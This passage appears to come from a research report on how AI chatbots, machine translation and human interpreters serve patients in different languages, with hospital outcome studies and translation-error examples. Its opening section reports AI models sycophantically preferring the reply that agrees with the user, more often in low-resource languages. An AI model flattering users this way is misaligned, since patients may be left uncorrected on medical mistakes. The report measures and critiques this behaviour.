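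| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training, such as Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Safety-critical topics got no special protection. Between the first and last groups of languages, Qwen's rate rose by 19.8 percentage points on these topics and by 18.2 points on neutral ones.

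Shah and colleagues chose this forced-choice design because graders cannot easily tell whether a garbled reply agrees with the user. But a model that could not read Khmer at all would have no basis for choosing between the replies and might still pick the agreeing one about half the time. Most of the rates in the last column are close to half, so some of the increase may reflect incomprehension. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for safety-critical topics, where several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

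The design also can't show what a model would write unprompted, or whether it would change its answer if the user insisted. The items were opinions, so the rates don't predict how often a chatbot would agree with a patient's mistake about her tablets.

The exceptions in the table are encouraging. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in the high-resource one. Its sycophancy rate jumped only in languages it wasn't trained on. Shah and colleagues credit both the training data and a tokeniser that suits Indian scripts, though their results cannot separate the two. Either way, the gap seems to depend on choices developers can change.

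### Warmth and rigour in Claude's answers

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, a commercial product. In each, the user had asked for something with no single right answer, such as feedback on a business plan. Claude labelled its own answers with the values they expressed, using a list of 339 that included encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then condensed the labels into four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

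Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often affirmed people's ideas and work. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic, although the balance between caution and deference varied less between languages.

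The analysis does not establish that a patient with a mistaken belief is less likely to hear a correction in Arabic than in English, though this might be so if medical conversations followed the same pattern. Warmth is different from sycophancy, and a good nurse can be kind while telling a patient she is wrong. A warmer tone may also suit the conventions of some languages, and Anthropic does not yet know how much of the variation is desirable.

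There are other reasons for caution. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values expressed, and any weakness in Claude's reading of Hindi or Arabic could affect the labels. Anthropic did not measure what happened to the users. The sample also covers only the most common languages, which leaves out most low-resource ones, where the studies of smaller models suggest the problem would be worst.

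### People in crisis

Refusing a dangerous request is only a small part of helping someone who is thinking of suicide. *DistressBench* (2026) tests other parts as well, using 718 English conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median score among 25 leading models was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content, but 70.3% for offering usable resources and 46.0% for de-escalation. A clinic that compared only how often its model gave harmful answers in each language might find no gap and still be giving poor support in all of them.

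Results for individual languages are scarcer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests on suicide and self-harm. For single messages that might indicate risk, 99.30% of responses were harmless without a system prompt, and all were harmless on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own app. Both figures combine results from Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so they don't show how the model performed in each language.

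Pooling results across languages can hide a gap between them, but not a very large one here. If each language had the same number of messages and every failure occurred in one language, about 95% of the responses in that language would still have been harmless. Yoruba was not in the test, so the figure doesn't show how often responses in Yoruba would be harmless.

Longer conversations were harder for the model. It behaved appropriately throughout 60% of them without a system prompt (margin of error 14 points) and 94% on Claude.ai (7 points). The difference matters to a clinic that builds its own chatbot on the model, because the clinic does not get Claude.ai's instructions automatically. Anthropic encourages such customers to add comparable safeguards, but the clinic would also need to know whether instructions written in English work as well when the patient writes in Yoruba. The card does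 not split these results by language.

A translated test may not show whether a model's protections hold in another language, because people express distress differently in different languages. *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish, uses local material because idioms, indirect signs of distress and crisis services differ from those English speakers use. A Yoruba speaker in the United States needs a chatbot that recognises a Yoruba way of hinting at suicide and refers her to an American service where someone can speak with her.

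## What happens to patients who get worse language service?

The chatbot tests described so far measure what a model writes, but not how it affects the reader. Hospital researchers have recorded injuries, lengths of stay and return visits among patients with limited English proficiency (LEP). Many of their studies compare how LEP patients and English speakers fare. Fewer examine whether a better interpreter would have helped, which is more useful for a deployer to know. The strongest evidence on this comes from one floor of one hospital.

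### Harm in hospital

*Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals* (2007), an early pilot study by Divi, Koss and colleagues, compared harm to patients with limited English proficiency (LEP) with harm to English speakers. It used 1,083 adverse event reports, which staff file when something goes wrong in a patient's care, from six hospitals over seven months. Some physical harm occurred in 49.1% of the 251 events involving LEP patients and 29.5% of the 832 involving English speakers. The harm to LEP patients was also more serious, with about 23% of all their events causing at least moderate harm, compared with 7% for English speakers.

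These are shares of reported events, not a patient's risk of being harmed. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 LEP patients and files 20 reports about them, 10 of which involve harm. It also treats 1,000 English speakers and files 40 reports about them, 12 of which involve harm. Harm then appears in 50% of the reports about LEP patients and 30% of those about English speakers, close to the real shares. Yet English speakers are harmed slightly more often, at 1.2% of patients against 1.0%.

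Divi and colleagues could not calculate the risk because they asked hospitals for random samples of reports and did not count patients. Of the 251 LEP reports, 157 came from one hospital and only one came from another. Their statistical tests accounted for differences between hospitals, but the two headline percentages do not.

Reporting habits could also distort the comparison. If patients who can't easily complain leave minor problems unreported, the reports that remain will look more serious. Research by Khan and colleagues makes this plausible. It found that parents with LEP were one-fourth as likely as other parents to say they would freely speak up about something that might harm their child's care, and one-fifth as likely to say they would question a provider's decisions (Medical Xpress, 2022). Silence can also harm patients directly. If a parent notices the wrong medicine and says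 nothing, the child may still be given it.

In an earlier study by Khan's team, published in 2020, researchers at seven North American hospitals looked for adverse events themselves instead of relying on staff to report them. They checked children's records every weekday and interviewed families, and pairs of physicians then judged each suspected event without knowing which language the parents preferred. At least one adverse event happened to 26 of 147 children whose parents were more comfortable in a language other than English (17.7%), and to 146 of 1,519 children whose parents were comfortable in English (9.6%). The difference in risk is about eight children in a hundred.

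The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds were 2.1 times as high in the first group, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.7, after the researchers adjusted for chronic illness, length of stay, and the parents' race and education. They did not adjust for income, which was lower in those families. All seven hospitals had interpreters available in person, by telephone or by video, so availability alone was not enough to close the gap.

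### Trained and untrained interpreters

Recordings of medical visits show how poor interpreting could harm patients. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, describes a 2003 study by Flores and colleagues of 13 visits with Spanish-speaking families. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and instructions about how much antibiotic to give and for how long. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic normally swallowed, into both of her child's ears.

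*Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* (Odedra, Averill and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, includes a larger study by Flores and colleagues. The 2012 study analysed 57 recorded visits to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc interpreter, and 10 had none. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have affected the child's care.

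| Who interpreted | Share of errors with potential clinical consequences |
|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 12% |
| Ad hoc interpreter | 22% |
| Nobody | 20% |

On this measure, having an untrained interpreter was no better than having none. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less training. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors were potentially consequential, compared with 12% for the other group. Years of experience made no clear difference.

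The study is small and covers one language. Interpreters were not assigned at random, so the three groups of visits may have differed in difficulty. The researchers judged what each error could have led to, but did not establish whether any child was harmed. Still, a later systematic review of hospital care for migrant and refugee children reached a similar conclusion. *Challenges in the Medical and Psychosocial Care of the Paediatric Refugee* summarises the review as finding that an ad hoc interpreter, or none, is inferior to a professional one.

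Misunderstandings matter most when a family is about to manage care on its own. Half of the 24 studies of safety risks that Odedra and colleagues reviewed concerned discharge and follow-up. In one, 31% of discharge conversations had no interpreter, and families who had a professional interpreter were more likely to get full instructions. In another, Spanish-speaking parents made more dosing mistakes after leaving the emergency department, even after the researchers adjusted for income and health literacy. Accurate interpreting can't fix an unclear explanation, and a third study found gaps in what families understood about the diagnosis and warning signs whether or not they'd had an interpreter.

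### Length of stay, and who gets an interpreter

Good interpreting might also shorten hospital stays and reduce readmissions. Lindholm and colleagues (2012) studied 3,071 patients with limited English proficiency admitted to a hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, over three years. Only 39% had a professional interpreter on both the day of admission and the day of discharge. Patients who had none at admission, or none on either day, stayed between 0.75 and 1.47 days longer than those who had one on both days. Patients who had an interpreter on at least one of the two days were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days than those who had none on either.

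Every patient in the study had an interpreter at some point, and 75% spoke Spanish or Portuguese (UMass Medical School, 2012). The study therefore compares patients who had an interpreter at the start and end of their stay with patients who had one only in between, which makes the size of the difference surprising. One reason to doubt it is that interpreters were not assigned at random on the first day. A patient who arrives at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is less likely to get one, and may also wait longer for a scan or a specialist. The researchers adjusted for age, severity of illness and other factors, but these would not capture the hour of arrival.

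López, Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Use of interpreters by physicians for hospitalized limited english proficient patients*, found nearly the opposite. At a large academic hospital, 564 of 4,224 patients had limited English proficiency (LEP), and about two-thirds of those had no recorded interpreter visit. These patients went home sooner than English speakers. LEP patients whose physician had used an interpreter tended to stay longer than those without one, and were just as likely to be readmitted.

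López and colleagues suspect that physicians were saving interpreters for the sickest patients. Longer stays may also have made interpreter use more likely, because a patient who stays two weeks has more days on which an interpreter might come than one who leaves the next morning. Length of stay is less of a problem in Lindholm's study, since every patient has exactly one day of admission and one of discharge.

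Length of stay is hard to interpret because a short stay can mean either that the doctors found the problem quickly or that they never heard about many of the symptoms. Readmission is easier to interpret, though some patients will return even when everyone communicated well.

### A telephone at every bed

The best way to avoid these selection problems is to improve the service for everyone at once. A San Francisco hospital did this in July 2008, and Karliner, Pérez-Stable and Gregorich studied the result in *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Decreases Readmission Rates* (2017). This was a natural experiment, meaning that the hospital made the change and researchers did not assign patients to groups.

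The hospital's medicine floor put a telephone with two handsets beside the bed of every LEP patient. One button connected the patient and a staff member to a trained medical interpreter, day or night, in more than 100 languages. Before then, the floor had at most five such telephones, which were kept on carts at the nursing station or in locked cabinets and were often in use elsewhere. Staff could also book an in-person interpreter, but only during business hours.

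The arrangement lasted eight months, until the hospital remodelled the floor in March 2009 and removed the telephones from the bedsides. Between 32 and 44 of the original 66 telephones remained elsewhere on the floor, but staff could no longer reach them as easily.

Karliner and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change, the eight months with bedside telephones and the ten months afterwards. They studied 8,077 discharges of patients aged 50 or over. LEP patients accounted for 1,963 of these, and Chinese speakers for half of the LEP discharges. English speakers on the same floor served as a comparison group, since the telephones should not have affected them.

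| | Before | Bedside telephones | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter calls per LEP discharge | 1.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| LEP patients readmitted within 30 days | 17.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| English speakers readmitted within 30 days | 16.7% | 19.7% | 17.6% |

The researchers then adjusted for age, insurance, diagnosis, severity of illness and other differences. Before the change, the odds of readmission for LEP patients were about the same as for English speakers (1.07 times). They fell to 0.64 times with the bedside telephones, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 0.95, and rose to 1.09 times afterwards. Length of stay did not change.

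This is much better evidence than a comparison of patients who happened to get an interpreter with patients who didn't. Every LEP patient on the floor had a telephone, so the result doesn't depend on which of them the staff thought needed one. The improvement also began and ended at about the same time as the telephone access, and any other explanation would have to account for that timing.

One weakness of this result is that readmissions of English speakers rose by three percentage points while the telephones were in place, and Karliner and colleagues don't know why. The rate for patients with limited English proficiency fell by 4.4 points, so the difference between the groups changed by 7.4 points. About two-fifths of that change came from the English speakers, who never used the telephones. If the cause of the rise affected only English speakers, the 4.4-point fall is the better estimate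 of the telephones' effect.

In the ten months afterwards, staff were still making 5.9 calls per LEP discharge, more than three times the original number, yet readmissions rose above their original level. This is harder to explain, because if each call did some good, part of the benefit should have lasted. Perhaps brief, unplanned calls matter most, such as when a nurse checks on pain at night, and these were the ones that stopped. The pattern for Spanish speakers is consistent with this. Their calls rose from 1.3 to 8.5 per discharge and then fell to 4.3, the steepest drop of any group, probably because staff who knew a little Spanish went back to relying on it. But the records do not show what the calls were about or which patients they were for, so this is a guess.

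Chance may also explain part of the drop in readmissions. The readmission figures for the telephone period cover only 365 LEP discharges. At 13.4%, that is about 49 readmissions, compared with 65 expected at the earlier rate. The main finding therefore rests on a difference of about 16 readmissions on one floor of one hospital.

The same arithmetic lowers the estimated savings. Karliner and colleagues calculated that the telephones averted 119 readmissions and saved the hospital $161,404 a month. That can't be right, because only about 65 readmissions were expected without the telephones. At their figure of $11,086 per hospital stay, 16 fewer readmissions would save about $177,000. Subtracting $28,001 for the calls leaves roughly $149,000 over eight months, or a little under $19,000 a month.

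On these numbers, the telephones still saved money, since avoiding three readmissions would have covered the cost of all the calls. The company that sold the interpreting gave the hospital the equipment for free, so another hospital might need to avoid a few more readmissions to break even.

*Increased Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Improves Informed Consent* (Lee, Pérez-Stable and colleagues, 2017) found that bedside telephones also improved informed consent, which requires a patient to understand a procedure before agreeing to it. Better understanding could plausibly reduce readmissions, though a patient who understands a procedure may still not know what to do at home.

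Other attempts to increase the use of interpreters have achieved less. *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings*, a systematic review, describes an urgent-care unit for cancer patients that gave clinicians an app with a link to telephone interpreters. Calls rose from 0.15 to 0.26 per visit, but the gain did not last. One of the programmes that Odedra and colleagues reviewed trained staff and added reminders to the medical record. Staff then recorded whether they had used an interpreter in 76% of visits, up from 10%, but they used telephone interpreters in only 18.6%.

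### Changing how staff talk to families

Besides interpreters, a change in how staff talk to families may help. In *Language-Related Safety Disparities Following a Health Literacy-Informed Rounds Intervention*, Yin, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked again at the seven children's units from Khan's earlier study. Partway through that earlier study, the units had introduced structured ward rounds that involved the family and aimed to make information easier to understand.

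Before the change, 18.8% of children whose parents had limited comfort with English experienced preventable adverse events, compared with 7.6% of other children. Afterwards, the rates fell to 6.4% and 5.3%, narrowing the gap from 11.2 percentage points to 1.1.

The percentages for the first group come from about 13 of 69 children before and 5 of 78 after, so they could easily have come out differently. After adjustment, the odds in the second period were 1.26 times as high for these children as for other children, but the plausible range ran from 0.42 to 3.75, which is compatible with no gap or a large one. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old rounds. Parents with limited comfort in English still reported worse communication with nurses.

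Randomised trials would give stronger evidence, but those in Odedra and colleagues' review compare one professional service with another. One trial gave families in a paediatric emergency department a telephone interpreter, an in-person interpreter or a bilingual physician, and agreement between parents and providers was high in all three groups. In another, parents understood their child's diagnosis better with a video interpreter than with a telephone interpreter, but video cost more. No trial in the review compared families who had a professional service with families who did not. Withholding the service would be hard to justify, and in the United States it would conflict with the duty to provide interpreters.

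### Emergency patients and the problem of confounding

A doctor who can't get a clear history may order extra tests or keep the patient overnight as a precaution. Schulson, Novack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Care for Patients with Limited English Proficiency* (2018), looked for this pattern in 57,435 visits to one Boston emergency department, 5,241 of them by patients with limited English proficiency (LEP). After adjustment, LEP patients had 1.11 times the odds of an X-ray or ultrasound and 1.09 times the odds of admission compared with other patients. They were no more likely to return within 72 hours.

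Schulson and colleagues call these differences small and are unsure whether they matter clinically. The differences also vary by language. Spanish speakers had more scans than English speakers but only 0.80 times the odds of admission. The higher admission rate came mainly from speakers of less common languages, for whom the hospital more often had to telephone an outside interpreter. Poor access to interpreters could explain this if it led to cautious admissions, but the researchers had no record of which patients got an interpreter. Spanish and Russian speakers also had more tests, although interpreters for both languages were available around the clock.

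The study illustrates confounding, where another difference between two groups produces what looks like an effect of language. The patients with limited English proficiency (LEP) were about ten years older than the English speakers. More than a third had not finished high school, compared with 5.4% of English speakers. They were also more likely to have public insurance for people on low incomes or to pay for their own care (41.4%, compared with 15.3%).

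Adjusting for these and other characteristics removed most of the raw differences. The odds ratio fell from 1.24 to 1.09 for admission and from 1.36 to 1.03 for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A study that recorded more about the patients might have reduced the remaining differences further, or increased them, since adjustment can hide a real effect. For example, Schulson and colleagues adjusted for the final diagnosis, which depends partly on the tests doctors ordered.

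Reviews of the wider literature face the same difficulty. Chu, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Association between language discordance and unplanned hospital readmissions or emergency department revisits*, reviewed 49 studies of patients who did not share a language with their clinicians. Of the 31 that examined readmission in adults, only 11 found a statistically significant link with language. They pooled the 18 most comparable studies and found that the odds of readmission were 1.11 times as high for patients with a language barrier. If 17% of patients without a language barrier were readmitted, that would mean about 18.5% of patients with one.

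They then separated the studies by whether patients were known to have had interpreters. In studies that didn't specify this, the odds were 1.14 times as high as for English speakers. In studies where the hospital had provided interpreters or the researchers had confirmed their use, the odds were 0.90 times as high, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

We would expect this pattern if interpreters prevented readmissions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The second figure comes from only two studies according to the review's results section, although the abstract says four. Hospitals that make sure patients get interpreters may also be better at planning discharges. The review also includes the San Francisco experiment, so the pooled result may partly repeat that finding instead of confirming it independently.

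The results for children are just as uneven. Chu and colleagues found slightly higher odds (1.12 times) of returning to the emergency department within 72 hours, but none of the three readmission studies that adjusted for other differences found a clear effect. In Odedra and colleagues' review, one study linked limited English to a higher risk of a burst appendix, while another found no link between a language barrier and diagnostic errors. Some studies found longer emergency visits, and one found shorter visits.

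The studies disagree partly because they identify LEP patients differently. Some use the patient's preferred language, and others use a bill for an interpreter, which misses everyone who needed one and went without. Even when studies cover the same group, the patients may have received very different services. Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries and found that professionals interpreted in 29% of the emergency visits that needed them. The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults, and the overall rate had not clearly changed since the 1990s. Departments varied so much that the predicted range for a new one was 0% to 79%. Without knowing a hospital's rate, a reader can't tell whether its LEP patients did badly because interpreters failed to help or because nobody called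 one.

### What carries over to AI

The studies by Divi, Khan's team and Schulson compare LEP patients with English speakers. They give a deployer reason to worry about LEP patients, but don't show how much a better interpreter would help them, let alone a better chatbot. Evidence that improving the service improves outcomes comes mainly from the San Francisco telephone study, with weaker support from Lindholm's study and the structured ward rounds. The recordings by Flores and colleagues help explain why it might, because trained interpreters made fewer of the mistakes that could change a child's treatment.

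None of these studies shows how many injuries a given language gap causes. A telephone at the bedside can make a conversation work that would otherwise have failed, but raising a model's exam score from 87% to 98% of its English score might prevent many injuries or none, depending on which questions the model stops getting wrong. The patients also differ, since those in San Francisco were over 50 and ill enough to be in hospital, while most people who message the clinic network want to book an appointment.

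A mediocre chatbot makes the Yoruba-speaking patient worse off if she would otherwise talk to a trained interpreter and a nurse, but it might be an improvement if she would otherwise rely on a cousin's help or not ask at all. Li and colleagues' figures suggest that a deployer should find out which situation applies before comparing its product with a professional interpreter who may seldom be available.

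Some of the lessons about behaviour carry over to chatbots more easily. Staff in San Francisco used interpreters far more when the telephone was within reach, and cut back when it wasn't, so a clinic that puts the option to reach a human behind several menus should expect few of its Yoruba speakers to find it. Khan's finding about parents who stay silent also suggests that the clinic shouldn't rely on complaints to judge the chatbot's advice, because Yoruba speakers could be getting worse advice and rarely complain.

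Direct evidence about AI is scarce. Odedra and colleagues found no study that had evaluated an AI translation tool in paediatric emergency care. The clinic network could gather some evidence by using the San Francisco design. It would switch its Yoruba service to a stronger model on a known date, leave the English service unchanged, and compare missed appointments and unfinished courses of tablets in both groups before and after. Because it has few Yoruba-speaking patients, it would need to pool its results with other clinics. Even on a busy hospital floor, the difference was only 16 readmissions.

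## How well do machines translate in clinics and courts?

Researchers know little about what happens to patients who rely on AI translation, but they have checked many of the translations. Most of this work concerns discharge instructions, the written advice patients take home about medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs. The clinic network might also use machine translation for leaflets and nurses' messages, even if its chatbot writes its answers directly in Yoruba.

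### Google Translate before chatbots

Google changed Google Translate's algorithm in 2017 and reported a significant improvement. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested the new version on 100 sets of instructions that emergency department staff had typed for their patients. Translators turned the Spanish and Chinese versions back into English, and clinicians compared them with the originals. They judged 92% of the 647 sentences accurate in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. They found errors that could cause significant harm in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese.

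These per-sentence rates can understate the risk to a patient, who takes home a whole set of instructions. The Chinese versions contained 50 potentially harmful sentences, so up to half of the 100 patients could have received at least one, though the number would be far lower if the errors were clustered in a few sets. Sentences about medicines were riskier than average, and 16% of them were potentially harmful in Chinese.

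Some of the errors began with the clinician's writing. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and Google Translate translated "stain" literally. Someone reading the English would have guessed what the clinician meant. Among sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, 41% were mistranslated into Chinese and 20% into Spanish, about twice the usual rates, so a hospital could prevent some errors by correcting the English first.

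*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) covers seven languages but only 20 common phrases. Native speakers who did not work in health care read each translation and explained in English what it meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 83% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 78% in Vietnamese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Where the English told patients to take ibuprofen for pain, one Armenian translation told them to take an anti-tank missile. The first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the software had laid out the text from left to right.

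Only two people judged the Armenian phrases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%. Even the top of that range is far below the Spanish result. Taira and colleagues did not count harmful errors, but they scored severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The average was 4.8 in Spanish and 3.4 in Armenian.

### Discharge instructions since 2024

Unlike either of these studies, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine translations with human ones. Professionals and an AI tool each translated 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into four languages. The instructions were divided into 148 short sections, and other professional translators graded each translated section without knowing whether a person or the AI tool had produced it. The table shows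 how often they found an error that could at least delay a child's care.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sets, AI | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI made no more consequential errors per section than the professional translators. Eight of its whole sets contained at least one such error, compared with four of theirs, but that difference could be due to chance. With the AI's Somali translations, nearly every family would have gone home with at least one consequential error.

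Much of the gap between the Chinese result and the far lower 8% that Khoong and colleagues found comes from counting errors by section rather than by sentence. If 8% of sentences contain a harmful error and the errors fall at random, about 28% of four-sentence sections will contain one. The graders in Seattle were probably also stricter, since they found consequential errors in 59% of the professionals' Chinese sets. A hospital that requires zero errors from AI is therefore setting a standard that its human translators don't meet.

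The Seattle tool was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a system built only for translation. The hospital had also considered a large language model, but its staff preferred the dedicated translator after a trial of two sets of instructions per language. Its informatics leaders also worried that a language model might invent content. The hospital could train the tool on its own translated leaflets in Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese, but the supplier had not enabled this option for Somali.

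Language models have often, but not always, translated better than older tools. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%, according to a 2026 review, *Beyond translation*. The review also reports that up to 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

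The results for Vietnamese conflict. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), which used urology leaflets, ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences and Google Translate 10.6%. But *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no harmful errors in Vietnamese from ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot or Google Translate. ChatGPT-4 also made none in Albanian or Portuguese, while the other two tools made some. However, Wu and colleagues used only four sets of instructions, none longer than 109 words, so each tool produced just 12 translations across the three languages. A tool that makes harmful errors in about one in five translations could still make none in 12.

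The case for machine translation is strongest in Spanish. ChatGPT considerably outperformed Google Translate on the Spanish urology leaflets. In a small pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), reviewers found Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable and flagged only one, because Spanish vocabulary differs between regions.

Published tests also lag behind the products. Wu and colleagues tested the versions available in September 2024, but their results were not published until April 2026. Current models probably translate better, but a hospital that wants to use one for Somali would still need to test the model on the hospital's own instructions.

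### Live interpreting

Interpreting a conversation is harder than translating a leaflet because the system has to recognise the speech, translate it and speak the result, and a mistake at one stage carries into the next.

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 passages of real speech by doctors, which averaged 79 words and kept every "um". In early 2026, a researcher read the passages aloud to Google Translate's voice mode for translation into each of six languages. Trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators translated both versions back into English, and a clinician who did not know which version was which looked for errors that mattered medically.

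| Language | Clinically wrong passages out of 14, app | Clinically wrong passages out of 14, interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

Overall, the app got 33.3% of the passages clinically wrong, and the interpreters got 4.8% wrong. In one case, the doctor said "every morning even if you don't have a headache", and the patient would have heard "if you don't have a headache every morning".

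Fourteen passages per language are too few to rank the languages precisely, and some errors may have arisen in the translation back into English. The human results also depend on the individual interpreter. The Amharic interpreter did barely better than the app, which may reflect that person's skill or a problem with the back-translation. All the interpreters had completed a recognised four-week course, but none held national certification.

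LingualAI, a purpose-built app developed by the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, did better in Spanish. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared it with certified interpreters on 33 lines of scripted dialogue from an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5. The researchers decided beforehand to call the app "non-inferior" on a measure if the whole plausible range for its shortfall was below 0.30 points.

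LingualAI passed on terminology, meaning and completeness. It failed on clarity, fluency and the clinicians' confidence in using the interpretation, which averaged 4.22 for the app and 4.82 for the interpreters. With a stricter margin of 0.20 points, the app passed only on terminology. The raters may have recognised the synthetic voice and marked it down. The scripts left out the interruptions and half-finished sentences of a real visit, and the ratings do not show how often the app made a dangerous mistake.

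Clinicians may not notice when a live translation fails. Feinberg and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of machine-interpreted consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%. Feinberg and colleagues suspect the professionals were overconfident, but clumsy interpreting may also have been good enough for many of those visits. Without a check on what the patients understood, one can't tell which explanation is right.

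### Trials in hospitals

Hospitals are already testing these tools, although this evidence is still limited. Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is trialling a real-time interpreting tool in its hospitals and clinics, starting with ten common languages. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* that 45% of Monash's patients speak a language other than English at home. Robin Mann, Monash's chief digital and information officer, said the technology "seeks to enhance safety, reduce misunderstandings, and improve shared decision-making". Monash will keep professional interpreters, especially for complex or sensitive conversations. The June announcement gave no accuracy results, and Heidi, which makes the tool, is helping to evaluate it.

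The Southern Health and Social Care Trust in Northern Ireland began piloting a handheld translation device in September 2024 and soon supplied it to at least 20 general practices, according to Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024). St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025 and asked technology companies for price quotes the following summer. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reports that the hospital wants a tool for urgent situations and for quick questions about a patient's medical history.

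In December 2026, the Irish Times columnist Newton Emerson argued that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places. Emergency departments are demanding settings, with noise, hurry and frightened patients, but accuracy in the studies above varied enormously by language. Success in one department is therefore weak evidence for another whose patients speak different languages. At St James's, Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish made up 70% of the interpreting assignments. A tool that handled those five well would look successful overall even if it failed most of the remaining patients.

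### The errors that matter most

An overall accuracy rate gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a reversed instruction. The examples below show five kinds of error that can change what a person does or what an official believes. Khoong and colleagues recorded the instruction, dose and date errors, and Taira and colleagues recorded the drug name error. The pronoun error comes from an American asylum case that Andrew Deck described in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

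| Error | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Hold the kidney medicine | Keep taking the kidney medicine |
| Dose | Valium 5 mg every 8 hours for muscle spasms | Every 8 hours take 5 mg muscle spasm |
| Date | An eye appointment tomorrow | An eye appointment in the morning |
| Name | Coumadin, a blood thinner | Soybean |
| Pronoun | I | We |

In medical English, to "hold" a medicine means to stop taking it for now. Google Translate missed this meaning in both Spanish and Chinese, and the clinicians rated both errors life-threatening. This fits a 2021 study, described in Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, which concluded that common words with a special medical sense had become a greater problem for machine translation than complex jargon.

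Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A patient who reads that her soybean level is too high will suspect a mistake and may ask about it. "Keep taking the kidney medicine" sounds like normal advice, so she has no reason to ask. The garbled dose is in between, because the Chinese version dropped the word "Valium" and a reader might apply the 5 mg to ibuprofen, the medicine listed just before it. As models become more fluent, they should make fewer obvious errors like the soybean one, but any errors that remain will be harder for a patient to spot.

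The date error may have arisen in the testing itself, when a translator turned the Spanish back into English, because *mañana* means both "tomorrow" and "morning". The clinicians judged the error insignificant, but a patient who doesn't know which morning to come could miss the appointment.

### Asylum claims and police searches

Confusing "I" with "we" would rarely hurt a patient, but it can ruin an asylum claim because officials compare a person's accounts and treat inconsistencies as a sign of lying. The woman in Deck's report, a Pashto speaker who had fled Afghanistan, told interviewers that she had been alone during a particular event. Her written statement seemed to say that others were with her, and a US court rejected her claim. A translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

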